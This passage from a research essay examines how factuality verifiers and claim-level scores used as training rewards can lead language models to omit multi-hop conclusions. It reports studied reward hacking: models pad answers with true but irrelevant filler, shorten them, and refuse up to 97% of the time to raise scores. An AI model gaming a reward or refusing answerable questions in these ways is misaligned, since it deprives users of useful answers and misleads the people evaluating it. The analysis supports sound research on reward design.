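Even a flawless verifier can cause a model to leave out too much. Take again a model that gets each fact right 95% of the time, and assume it combines them without error, so that 95%, 90% and 86% of its one-, two- and three-hop claims are true. (This treats the last group as having exactly three hops.) About 15% of the true claims have three hops, and a perfect filter would leave that share unchanged. Training at β = 0.1 would cut it to 8% if the model could learn only which kinds of claim are risky.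 The model could not drop only the false three-hop claims, so it would make fewer true ones as well.

### When the effect occurs

A model can drop a kind of claim only if it has something else to say. A direct question such as "By how many months was service overdue?" leaves no alternative, because any proper answer has to connect the same three facts. If all the possible answers have the same acceptance rate, the factor exp(r/β) multiplies each answer's probability equally and cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled, leaving them unchanged.

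If the verifier rejects every answer to such a question, all the rewards are 0, and GRPO doesn't favor any answer over another. Egashira and colleagues note that a verifier that rejects everything in a domain can cause training there to plateau. The model fails to improve at these questions, but it doesn't learn to avoid their conclusions. A false acceptance would be more damaging. If the verifier passed "24 months" because that number appears in one of the sources, training would favor a wrong answer and make the model less accurate.

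In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues rigged a verifier to reject correct arithmetic answers that contained a common piece of mathematical formatting. The models stopped using the formatting and eventually did about as well as models trained with an accurate verifier. They lost nothing important because the formatting was optional. But when a verifier rejects a conclusion, the model may only be able to avoid the penalty by leaving the conclusion out.

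For this shift to happen, the model must also lose little reward by leaving out a hard-to-check conclusion. In the worked example, a bonus of 0.25 for stating a three-hop conclusion would raise its expected reward to 0.95 and restore the original odds against one-hop claims. But this bonus would reward false conclusions as much as true ones. If the developer gave it only when the verifier accepted the conclusion, it would have to be about 0.36 to have the same effect.

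Finally, the mix of claims shifts only if the verifier accepts some kinds more often than others. A verifier that accepts only 60% of each kind leaves the mix unchanged. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which a model cannot learn to avoid, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the answer. In the studies they survey, random errors mostly slow learning down.

There is reason to expect verifiers to make systematic errors when evidence is scattered across passages. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) tested a program that separates useful evidence from distractors by checking retrieved passages one at a time. On questions that need more than one passage, the program's score on this task rose from 0.664 to 0.881 when it received both necessary passages together.

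### Paying for work that can be measured

Employers face a similar problem when they can measure only part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

In the model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills, which the school tests, and t₂ into higher-order thinking, which it cannot test. The effort costs the teacher C(t₁, t₂) and brings the school a benefit B(t₁, t₂). The test result is t₁ plus random noise, and the teacher receives a fixed salary plus α for each point. Write C₁ and C₂ for the cost of a little more effort on each task. The teacher chooses the efforts so that

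C₁ = α and C₂ = 0.

The second condition means that the teacher does some unpaid work on higher-order thinking, up to the point where more of it would become a burden. If a larger bonus raises t₁, the teacher adjusts t₂ to keep C₂ at zero, so

dt₂/dt₁ = −C₁₂/C₂₂.

Here C₁₂ is the amount by which extra effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. It is positive when the tasks compete for the teacher's time. C₂₂ is always positive, so more work on tested skills then means less work on thinking. The best bonus for the school is

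α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)],

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task, r is the teacher's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. The numerator is the value of extra work on tested skills minus the value of the thinking that it displaces.

Suppose there is no noise, B₁ is 1, and each extra unit of tested work displaces half a unit of untested work. If B₂ is also 1, the best bonus is 0.5. If B₂ is 3, the best bonus is −0.5, so paying for test scores would do more harm than good. In a related example about a building contractor, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best when the unmeasured work is essential and both tasks draw on the same pool of effort. But when C₁₂ is negative, the tasks support each other, and a bonus for one increases effort on both.

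Both cases have counterparts in model training. Plain facts and synthesis compete if an answer has a length limit, or if the whole answer gets no reward when one claim is rejected. They support each other when synthesis depends on the facts. A model that learns to report service dates correctly has a better chance of working out how overdue the service was.

The analogy is inexact about effort and pay. A model has no salary, and the training formula has no term for dislike of work or risk. The closest equivalent to the teacher's dislike of work is the penalty for drifting from the original model, and the closest equivalent to a fixed wage is giving every answer the same reward, in which case GRPO changes nothing. Training can also be harsher than the teacher's contract. The school just doesn't pay for creative thinking, while GRPO makes an answer with a rejected conclusion less likely, which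 is more like a fine.

Developers can examine their performance measure more easily than schools can. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), which applies the multitask model to AI, argues that the measure's structure is unusually transparent in AI. A developer can run the verifier on thousands of labeled claims before training begins to find which kinds it undervalues.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving one employee the tasks that are easiest to measure and another the rest. A developer could train one model to extract facts under a strict verifier and have another draw the conclusions, which would still need to be checked some other way.

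### Persuading a listener who can check one fact

In the multitask model, the measure is given. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, instead ask what rule a listener should adopt when checking is limited. A speaker knows two facts and always wants the listener to accept a request. The listener wants to accept only justified requests but can check only one of the facts.

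In the first example, each of the two facts is a number between 0 and 1, with all combinations equally likely, and the request is justified if the numbers add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker and decides in advance which number to check will be wrong at least a quarter of the time. The best rule is to let the speaker choose which number to reveal and accept the request if that number is at least 2/3. This cuts the error rate to one in six.

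A speaker with 0.6 and 0.6 fails under that rule despite a total of 1.2, while a speaker with 0.7 and 0.1 succeeds with a total of 0.8. Every false rejection involves two moderately strong facts that justify the request only in combination. False rejections make up a third of the listener's mistakes and affect a ninth of all justified requests. Even the best rule available to someone who can check only one thing can therefore be biased against combined evidence.

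Glazer and Rubinstein's speaker cannot switch to a different request, but a model answering an open question can make a different claim. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik study an adviser who can choose which of several projects to recommend to a decision-maker, who may reject them all. Under some conditions, the adviser leans toward projects that look better, even when another project would be better for both the adviser and the decision-maker. This is closer to the harm from omission, because a good option goes unmentioned when a safer-looking one is available.

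Some claims depend entirely on the relation between two facts, as the overdue claim depends on the time between two dates. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, the speaker claims that two numbers are equal. If each can be any whole number from 1 to 10, seeing one of them gives the listener no useful information, and no rule does better than rejecting every claim. The listener is then wrong only when the speaker is honest, which is 10% of cases.

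The result changes if the speaker claims that the numbers are different. The listener can ask the speaker for both numbers, check one at random, and accept the claim unless that number differs from what the speaker said. An honest speaker always passes, and a dishonest one is caught half the time, so the error rate is 5%. Any rule that doesn't use randomness is wrong at least 9% of the time.

Random checking works here because only 10 of the 100 combinations make the claim false. If the speaker instead claims the numbers are equal, 90 combinations make the claim false, and a check that misses half of them would accept the claim far too often when it is false.

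## Scoring text by atomic claims

Most automatic factuality scores for long answers break each answer into atomic claims, which are small enough for a verifier to check one by one. The score is based on how many claims the verifier accepts. Researchers built these scores to compare models, and developers now also use them as training rewards.

### From an answer to a number

Scoring takes five steps, and language models usually do most of them:

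1. Extract the claims. "It was last serviced in March 2019 and failed in July 2022" contains two.
2. Restore missing context, here by replacing "it" with "the pump".
3. Retrieve evidence, usually by searching for the claim.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. Average the verdicts.

If an answer contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them, its precision is

P = S/T.

An answer with a single correct claim has perfect precision, so researchers often add a measure of recall, which rises until the answer has K supported claims. They then combine the two:

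R_K = min(1, S/K) and F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K).

With K set to 20, an answer with 15 supported claims out of 25 has a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.75 and an F1@20 of 0.67. An answer with five claims, all supported, has an F1@20 of 0.40. The choice of K is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers often use the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing, so K changes with the set of models. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues show that raising K from 5 to 29 lowers one model's score from 0.442 to 0.331 on the same biographies.

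Three earlier systems established this approach. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, split biographies into atomic claims, checked them against Wikipedia and reported precision. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (usually abbreviated SAFE, but unrelated to the 2026 prompting method of that name) followed in 2024. It covered other topics, rewrote vague references, discarded claims that were irrelevant to the question, and reported F1@K. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable, and it uses neighboring sentences as context, so it needs no separate rewriting step. It omits the relevance check because that check also removed many verifiable claims. It therefore gives a true claim full credit even if the claim is irrelevant to the question.

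These scores work fairly well on biographies. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compared three scoring systems with human labels for 157 biographies. The correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the system and its language model, and the average error was 8 to 10 percentage points. An overseer without time to check every biography can therefore use the scores to estimate which ones to distrust.

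The verdicts on individual claims are less reliable, and most of the mistakes are false rejections. Two researchers from Amatya et al. labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Among the claims they agreed on, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. If those rates held for the untrained model's biographies, in which VeriScore accepted about 35% of the claims, it would have rejected roughly 40% of the supported ones. This estimate is crude because the annotators agreed on only 203 claims and had balanced the sample by verdict and relevance. They also didn't record which claims were multi-hop, so the audit can't show whether VeriScore misjudged those more often.

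The retrieval step gives some reason to expect that scoring text by atomic claims would push models toward saying what is easy to check. A search for "the last service took place in March 2019" can find a page that states it, but a search for a new conclusion may find nothing because nobody has written it down. VeriScore gives a true claim without evidence the same verdict as a false one. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with the Wikipedia article about each person, the articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported.

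### Splitting the pump answer

Suppose a model writes: "Service is due every 24 months, but the last one was in March 2019, so the pump was 16 months overdue when it failed in July 2022, and neglect probably contributed." A program might extract five claims:

1. Service of the pump is due every 24 months.
2. The last service of the pump was in March 2019.
3. The pump failed in July 2022.
4. The pump was 16 months overdue for service when it failed.
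5. Neglect probably contributed to the pump's failure.

The list drops the "but", which marked the conflict between the schedule and what happened, and the "so", which showed that the figure of 16 months follows from the other facts. Without the "so", claim 4 is a bare number, and the verifier has to find the three facts again and redo the calculation. The list also loses the emphasis, because an engineer would care most about claims 4 and 5, but each counts for a fifth of the score, the same as the date of the last service.

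A verifier that checks one source at a time would accept the first three claims and reject the other two, for a precision of 0.6. If the model left out both conclusions, its precision would rise to 1. A better verifier would also accept the overdue claim, but precision still would not reward the model for including it, because three supported claims out of three score the same as four out of four. F1@K would reward the extra claim, but no more than it would reward "pumps move fluids". VeriScore might classify the neglect judgement as unverifiable and not extract it, in which case including it would not change the model's score.

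Splitting a sentence into claims doesn't always remove the links between its parts. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) includes an example in which a model split a sentence about the actor Liam Neeson and *Schindler's List* into eight claims. One was that the film contributed to his recognition, which keeps the causal link as a separate claim. Another was that the mid-1990s "refers to the years around 1995", so splitting can also produce claims that no reader needs.

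### Restoring the context

A claim that is too short can match the wrong evidence. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim identifies her only by name, a verifier may accept it because of evidence about another Ann Jansson.

The remedy is decontextualization, or rewriting a claim so that it keeps its meaning when it stands alone. Gunjal and Durrett want the rewritten claim to identify everyone and everything in it while adding as little as possible. Among versions that do this, they prefer the one that the most documents would support. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is better than a version with her date of birth, because many articles about her won't mention the date. Their program first uses a language model to check whether several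 people or things share a name. If they do, the program adds a distinguishing detail, such as a profession.

Adding too much detail when rewriting a claim causes false rejections. To measure this, Gunjal and Durrett wrote articles that supported the original claim but left out a detail added in the rewrite. With a simple rewriting prompt, 13.4% of all claims went from supported to unsupported, and a manual check found the added detail excessive in 72.5% of these cases. With the stricter prompt from the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, the figures were 3.9% and 43.8%. Excessive detail therefore caused false rejections for about 10% of all claims with the simple prompt and 2% with the stricter one, although the articles were designed to expose the problem.

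Splitting text into claims removes information that decontextualization restores, so the score depends on how both steps are done. Wanner and colleagues scored the same set of biographies in several ways. The average score was 33.0% with plain atomic claims and 46.0% when those claims were rewritten to restore their context. They also showed the verifier both the short claim and its context, with instructions to judge only the claim. The averages then ranged from 41.5% to 61.5%, depending on how they had split and rewritten the text. A developer who used such a score as a reward would be choosing a standard along with the scoring method, perhaps without realizing it.

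When a claim is a conclusion, its missing context includes the facts that support it. With those facts restored, claim 4 would read: "The pump, which is due for service every 24 months and was last serviced in March 2019, was 16 months overdue when it failed in July 2022." This is easier to check, but it is nearly as long as the original sentence and no longer atomic. If the verifier can't find one of the dates, it will reject the whole claim.

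Liu and colleagues try to avoid this by splitting a claim into a core statement and qualifiers, which can give a time, a place, a cause or a position in a sequence. Their program, TriQua, scores the core and each qualifier separately, so one wrong date doesn't take away credit for the rest. This preserves some of the links that other methods drop, but it gives a cause no more weight than a date.

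### True claims in a misleading order

A score that ignores the links between claims also misses links that are wrong. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tests this with MontageLie, a set of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. Each accurate summary comes with misleading versions that describe the same events in a different order. In one example, a man's violence seems to be a reaction to a woman's outing with someone else, but the violence actually came first.

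Zheng and colleagues measured how often a scorer ranks an accurate summary above a misleading one, so 50% is no better than guessing. FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini, reached 50.5%. The same model reached 64.2% when it read each summary whole. Scorers that split the text into sentences did a little better than FActScore but stayed below 57%.

Their own scorer, DoveScore, checks events and timeless facts separately. It also compares the order of the supported events in the source and the summary, and lowers the event score when the orders differ. This raised the result to 65.3%, about 15 points above FActScore but barely better than reading the summary whole. All of these models are small or older, and a frontier model from 2026 might do much better at reading whole summaries. But it couldn't fix a scorer that judges each claim alone, because the separate claims no longer contain the necessary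 information.

Training on such a score would not reward a model for getting the connections between claims right, or for including them at all. "The pump failed because nobody serviced it" gets the same score as "nobody serviced the pump because it had failed", and as the two facts stated without a connection, unless the program extracts the cause as a separate claim.

### Whether splitting helps the verifier

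Splitting would still be worthwhile if it made verdicts more accurate. Tang and colleagues tested this with their MiniCheck verifiers and others and found no consistent gain. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with much larger models, using the set of claims that Seo and colleagues had cleaned. The verifier received the evidence with each claim, so it did not have to search. The table gives F1 scores, which reflect both false acceptances and false rejections. RefChecker reduces every claim to a subject, a relation and an object.

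| Method | All claims, 397-billion-parameter model | HoVer only | All claims, 122-billion-parameter model | HoVer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 86.2 | 83.9 | 87.6 | 85.2 |
| TriQua | 85.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 79.6 |
| VeriScore | 83.6 | 83.6 | 82.5 | 83.4 |
| RefChecker | 81.1 | 77.7 | 81.5 | 78.6 |

Checking claims whole gave the best result in every column. Most of TriQua's shortfall came from rejecting supported claims, because it rejects a whole claim if any part fails. However, Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the apparent mistakes and found that some were errors in the original labels.

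On HoVer, whose claims all need evidence from several articles, RefChecker and TriQua lost slightly more than on the collection as a whole, while VeriScore lost much less. Liu and colleagues suggest that VeriScore's full sentences preserve the wording that connects one fact to the next. For multi-hop claims, how a program splits a claim therefore seems to matter more than whether it does.

This comparison also leaves out the main advantage of splitting. For a long text on many subjects, small claims make better search queries and show the reader where the error is. A single verdict on a 25-claim biography would barely help anyone trying to correct it.

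Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking and found no criterion guaranteeing that the parts of a split claim are all true exactly when the whole is. They add that even a split that preserved truth might lose what a reader would infer from the whole. Extraction can also distort what the text says. Liu and colleagues report that, for long answers about varied subjects, language-model judges rated 7% to 9% of RefChecker's extracted claims as unsupported by the original text, compared with 3% to 4% of VeriScore's and about 2% of TriQua's. Some later filters track which claims depend on which.

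### When the score becomes the reward

A model can raise its precision by learning more, leaving out doubtful claims or adding safe ones. Leaving claims out is usually the easiest. Wang and colleagues trained models to have every claim pass. These models gave shorter answers, and on a set of difficult biography questions one refused about 30% of the time and another about 20%. The reward included a penalty of up to 0.2 for thin answers, which was evidently too small to prevent this.

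Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, also found that models trained on FActScore gained precision by giving up recall. To counter this, they had the original model answer each question eight times, checked its claims against Wikipedia and made a checklist of the supported ones. They then rewarded the trained model for accuracy and for the share of the checklist it covered. This directly penalizes omission and gave the best balance of precision and recall in their tests. But the checklist excludes any conclusion that the Wikipedia check rejects, so the checklist reward only encourages the model to include claims the verifier can already confirm.

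The three-part reward that Chen and colleagues designed has this form:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × J.

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total, so the first term is close to precision. The second term rewards detail. J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead. Chen and colleagues included the relevance term J because of a problem they saw in early experiments. When they asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then offered more information on immigration law and listed many correct facts about it.

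The pump example shows how such padding raises the first term. If the model lists the three basic facts and the verifier accepts them, the term is 3/4, or 0.75. Adding three true generalities about pumps raises it to 6/7, or 0.86. Adding the overdue claim instead lowers it to 3/5, or 0.60, if the verifier rejects that claim.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different versions of the reward and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

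| Reward terms | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

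When the reward covered only precision and detail, the model's answers had the highest precision and many more supported claims, yet GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers almost two-thirds of the time. Chen and colleagues found that general, less pertinent statements had inflated both numbers. Adding the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4%, and precision was less than two points lower than with the reward for precision alone. Giving detail a larger weight brought the general, less pertinent statements back.

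This is good evidence of reward hacking, because only the reward changed between the runs. It is weaker evidence about usefulness to readers, since no person judged the answers. Chen and colleagues also used VeriScore for both the reward and the final score, although with a different language model for each.

The relevance term is the only part of this reward that could reflect a missing conclusion, because the judge reads the whole answer. Whether it gives the model enough reason to include the conclusion depends on the answer's length. In the three-fact pump answer, the rejected overdue claim lowers the reward by 0.15, more than the 0.1 that the judge can add. In an answer with 25 supported claims, it would lower the reward by only about 0.04, so the model would gain by including it if the judge added 0.1 in response. Nobody knows how often one good inference leads the judge to do so.

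### Five methods on one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues retrained five factuality methods, including the one from Chen and colleagues, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. FLAME and FactAlign also score the claims in long answers. FLAME ranks answers by precision, and FactAlign uses F1@100. KnowRL and FAITH mainly train on short questions with known answers. Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published results of any of the five. They then used each method to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the resulting models on the same questions. The table gives the results for biographies, with precision and F1@20 calculated after a language model removed irrelevant claims from the supported ones.

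| Model | Claims | Supported claims | Relevant supported claims | Precision, relevant claims only | F1@20, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
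| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

No method significantly beat the untrained model overall. FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in the last column was statistically significant but tiny. FAITH's precision was significantly higher only because its outputs contained very few claims.

The FactGRPO result doesn't refute Chen and colleagues. Amatya and colleagues trained for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published amount, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Their gain in precision was also roughly a tenth of the published gains, which were around 20 points.

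They also found that 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler, meaning true claims that earn credit without addressing the question. When an earlier version, trained without the relevance term, was asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, its answer disclaimed knowledge of him and then explained what garden designers do. The factual part of the reward gave this answer 0.93 out of 1. Biographies with more filler earned higher rewards.

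The original model already padded its answers and this short training run changed little, so the 36% doesn't measure the effect of the training. Among the methods that gave long answers, between 178 and 223 of the 490 biographies contained filler, which puts 36% at the low end. Subtracting the relevant supported claims in the table from all supported claims leaves 1.4 filler claims per biography for the untrained model and 1.1 for FactGRPO. On a second set of questions, about more varied subjects, the figures were 4.0 and 4.4. The relevance labels also exaggerate the amount of filler. Where the human annotators reached a consensus on an "irrelevant" label, they agreed with it only 55% of the time. Chen and colleagues' longer runs are still the better evidence that the reward can increase padding.

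KnowRL's reward can favor refusing over answering. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. A model that is right with probability p can expect 3p − 1 points from an attempt, so refusing scores higher when p is below 2/3. In four of Amatya and colleagues' runs, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of the time. A fifth run used the same reward but had a low learning rate and a round of supervised training beforehand, and its model refused only 0.2% of the time. Amatya and colleagues therefore attribute the near-total refusal to the learning rate and the lack of prior supervised training, although the reward made refusal attractive.

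The released version of KnowRL refused 93% of 500 short factual questions. Its accuracy on KnowRL's published measure, which ignores refusals, rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. FAITH answered requests for a biography in about three words. Supervised training on short answers had already cut the average length from 274 words to 3 before reinforcement learning began.

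Some training did improve factuality without making answers much shorter. Amatya and colleagues tested the released version of FactAlign, which its developers had trained on a different model. Supported claims rose by 6%, unsupported claims fell by 19%, and the total stayed near 46 per answer. They also reproduced FLAME's gain in factuality with a 70-billion-parameter model, but not its reported result that answers stayed as helpful. A language-model judge preferred FLAME's answers to those of a conventionally trained model only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original work. Amatya and colleagues had to use their own reward models because FLAME's were unreleased, which may explain part of the difference.

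Accuracy fell on short questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, FactGRPO answered 23.1% of questions correctly, against 41.6% for the untrained model. The supervised stage, which teaches the model to reason at length in a set format, had already lowered accuracy to 23.6%, so the reward for atomic claims was not the main cause.

### Conclusions that nobody has counted

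These experiments measure shorter answers, refusals and true but irrelevant content. None of them labels claims by number of hops before and after training, so they don't show whether the models also stopped drawing conclusions from several facts. Win rates fell under Chen and colleagues' simpler rewards, which is consistent with such a change, but padding can also explain the fall.

One result from Chen and colleagues hints at the opposite. They had a language model classify the strategies in their trained model's reasoning, and synthesis was common, as were summarizing and comparing. But that reasoning comes before the final answer, and VeriScore checks only the answer, so the model could combine facts while thinking and still report them separately.

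Biography prompts are also a poor test of whether training makes a model drop its conclusions. "Tell me a bio of" someone calls mostly for dates, places and jobs, and a model can answer well without inferring anything. Questions that ask why something happened, or which of two options suits a given case, would require more inference. Amatya and colleagues have published their data and trained models, so a researcher could put such questions to the untrained model and the five trained ones, then count hops with Lei and colleagues' method. People would still have to judge which conclusions were true, because using VeriScore for this would carry its false rejections into the result.

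## Requiring support from a source

Factuality scores such as VeriScore rely on evidence found after a model has written its answer. Many developers instead give the model a set of passages and require it to support each sentence with one or more of them, usually by citing them. This makes checking much easier, because a reader or program only has to compare the answer with those passages. The model has more room to draw conclusions if a sentence doesn't have to follow its passage closely, and if several passages may support a sentence together.

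### From quotation to synthesis

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) sorts cited answers into five kinds. In the table, Q stands for the cited passages and u for the sentence that cites them.

| Kind of answer | Relation to the passages | Pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | The output is a list of the passages themselves | The relevant lines of the three documents |
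| Quoted | The sentence repeats the passages word for word, in quotation marks | According to the file, "the last service took place in March 2019". |
| Paraphrased | Same information in new words (Q ⇔ u) | The pump had its last service in March 2019. |
| Entailed | The passages imply the sentence (Q ⇒ u) | The pump was 16 months overdue for service when it failed. |
| Abstractive | The sentence may add claims that the passages don't support | Neglect probably contributed to the failure. |

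A paraphrase must carry exactly the same information as its passages. An entailed sentence can leave out details and compress several steps of reasoning into one, as long as it adds no new claim. Only entailed and abstractive sentences can contain synthesis, but they don't have to. For example, "The pump had a service in 2019" is an entailed sentence that only restates one passage without the month.

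The overdue claim also needs a rule that allows several passages to support a claim jointly. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) judges each sentence against all its cited pages together. A page that supports only part of the sentence still counts as a good citation if the pages jointly support all of it and no page does so alone. By this standard, the overdue claim passes if it cites all three sources. The checker instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, also allow joint evidence but forbid filling in missing premises. The neglect judgement would fail under those instructions because no source states that pumps break down without maintenance.

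When Worledge and colleagues collected answers from Google's Gemini in 2024, it attached at most one citation to each sentence, so it could not have fully cited the overdue claim. Finding citations for a finished sentence also takes a much larger search if the evidence is in several places. With ten candidate passages, a program needs ten checks to test each passage alone, but 45 to test every pair and 120 to test every group of three.

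### What readers gain from freer answers

Worledge and colleagues compared answers to 480 questions. Some were ordinary Google searches, while others asked for medical advice, an explanation a third-grader could follow, or a conclusion that connects facts from different sources. For each question, GPT-4 wrote an answer made mostly of quotations, then rewrote it in paraphrased, entailed and abstractive versions. These versions drew on the same passages and differed mainly in how freely GPT-4 could use them. The comparison also included Gemini and a system in which GPT-4 answered from memory and a Google tool then found citations.

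Thirty-one paid annotators rated the usefulness of answers on a scale from 1 to 3. They also judged, while being timed, whether the citations for a sentence supported everything in it. Citation coverage is the share of sentences that were fully supported.

Perceived usefulness was more than 200% higher for GPT-4's answers from memory than for the extractive lists, and citation coverage was more than 50% lower. Annotators took up to three times as long to check a sentence as they did with quoted answers, and rewording the quotations alone added over 40% to the time. The 200% figure can't describe the average rating, because a rating on a scale from 1 to 3 can rise by at most 200%. It presumably refers to a rescaled rating, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

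The fall in coverage is also easy to misread. The table shows the share of checked sentences that failed the coverage test.

| Answer | Sentences without full support | Words per answer | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 9.7% | 57 | 1.19 |
| Paraphrased | 11.3% | 60 | 1.33 |
| Entailed | 14.8% | 33 | 1.90 |
| Abstractive, rewritten from quotations | 23.8% | 38 | 1.75 |
| GPT-4 from memory, citations added later | 56.5% | 34 | 3.14 |
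| Gemini | 83.2% | 48 | 1.00 |

Moving from quoted to entailed answers let GPT-4 draw conclusions and lowered coverage by about five points. Most of the fall came in the last two rows, where the usual failure was a sentence with no citation at all. The headline drop of more than 50% is therefore mainly the result of adding citations late, and it greatly overstates how much coverage is lost to synthesis. Entailed sentences took longer to check than quoted ones, but entailed answers were much shorter, so checking a whole answer took about as long or somewhat longer.

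For questions that needed facts from several sources, paraphrasing the quotations did not make answers more useful, but entailed answers were clearly better. One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer identified one director as Argentine and the other as British but did not include the answer, "no". Worledge and colleagues examined 40 quoted answers that had received less than the top rating on such questions. Of these, 52.5% gave the premises without the conclusion, compared with 10% or less for the other kinds of question.

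This is direct evidence that requiring support can make a model omit conclusions, even when the questions ask for them outright. The 40 weak answers came from a sample of 153, so about 14% of the quoted answers to these questions lacked the conclusion. However, the omissions came from an instruction to answer in quotations, the strictest form of the rule. Entailed answers largely avoided the problem but covered slightly less. GPT-4 is also now an old model.

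### Copying in search engines

In a 2023 audit, Liu and colleagues had already found a conflict between citation accuracy and usefulness in four commercial search engines that write cited answers. They asked each engine 1,450 questions. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and citation precision, the share of citations that supported the sentence they were attached to, was 74.5%.

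Bing Chat had the highest citation precision, at 89.5%, and the lowest usefulness rating, 4.34 out of 5. YouChat had the lowest precision, at 63.6%, and the highest rating, 4.62. Across the four engines, the correlation between precision and usefulness was −0.96. A correlation this strong is less impressive with only four data points, and the ratings differed by at most 0.28 points. The engines also differed in many other ways.

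Still, the audit suggests a plausible cause. The engines whose sentences most resembled the cited pages tended to have higher precision, and Bing Chat's resembled them most. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution, which were accurately cited but did not answer the question. Another question was how many Grammys Beyoncé has without Destiny's Child. If no page gives that number, a model has to subtract one total from another. On questions like this, the engines often strung together related facts from several pages, and annotators found the prose much less fluent.

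Worledge and colleagues found no such conflict among their own GPT-4 versions, where citation precision stayed between 95% and 100%. They attribute this to choosing the quotations before writing the answer. A model can therefore achieve high precision without copying, at least when it starts from well-chosen passages.

### Synthesis by research agents

Research agents search the web over many steps and write long cited reports, so they have more material to combine than a search engine does. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) scores the quality of their reports separately from their citations, and *DEER* (2025) judges synthesis across the whole report and checks support for each claim. The table shows three agents' DeepResearch Bench results, as reprinted in *O-Researcher* (2026). Effective citations are those that support their statement.

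| Agent | Depth of analysis | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.5 | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| o3 Deep Research | 45.3 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 39.4 | 90.2% | 31.3 |

Perplexity's agent cited most accurately but produced the shallowest analysis. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) describes the gap between Gemini and Perplexity as a trade-off between breadth and accuracy. But Gemini beat o3 on every measure in the table, so accurate citation and depth don't always conflict. *ResearchRubrics* also reports that agents' performance falls faster as tasks require more sequential steps than as they require more parallel topics. That would make conclusions that take several steps scarce in reports even without a citation rule.

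More recent benchmarks still find weak links between reports and evidence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites the DeepTRACE audit, in which citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across agents. *MiroEval* (2026) found that a substantial part of the reports' content could not be traced to anything in the research process. That content may be invention, the model's own knowledge or legitimate synthesis, and an overseer would want to treat these cases differently.

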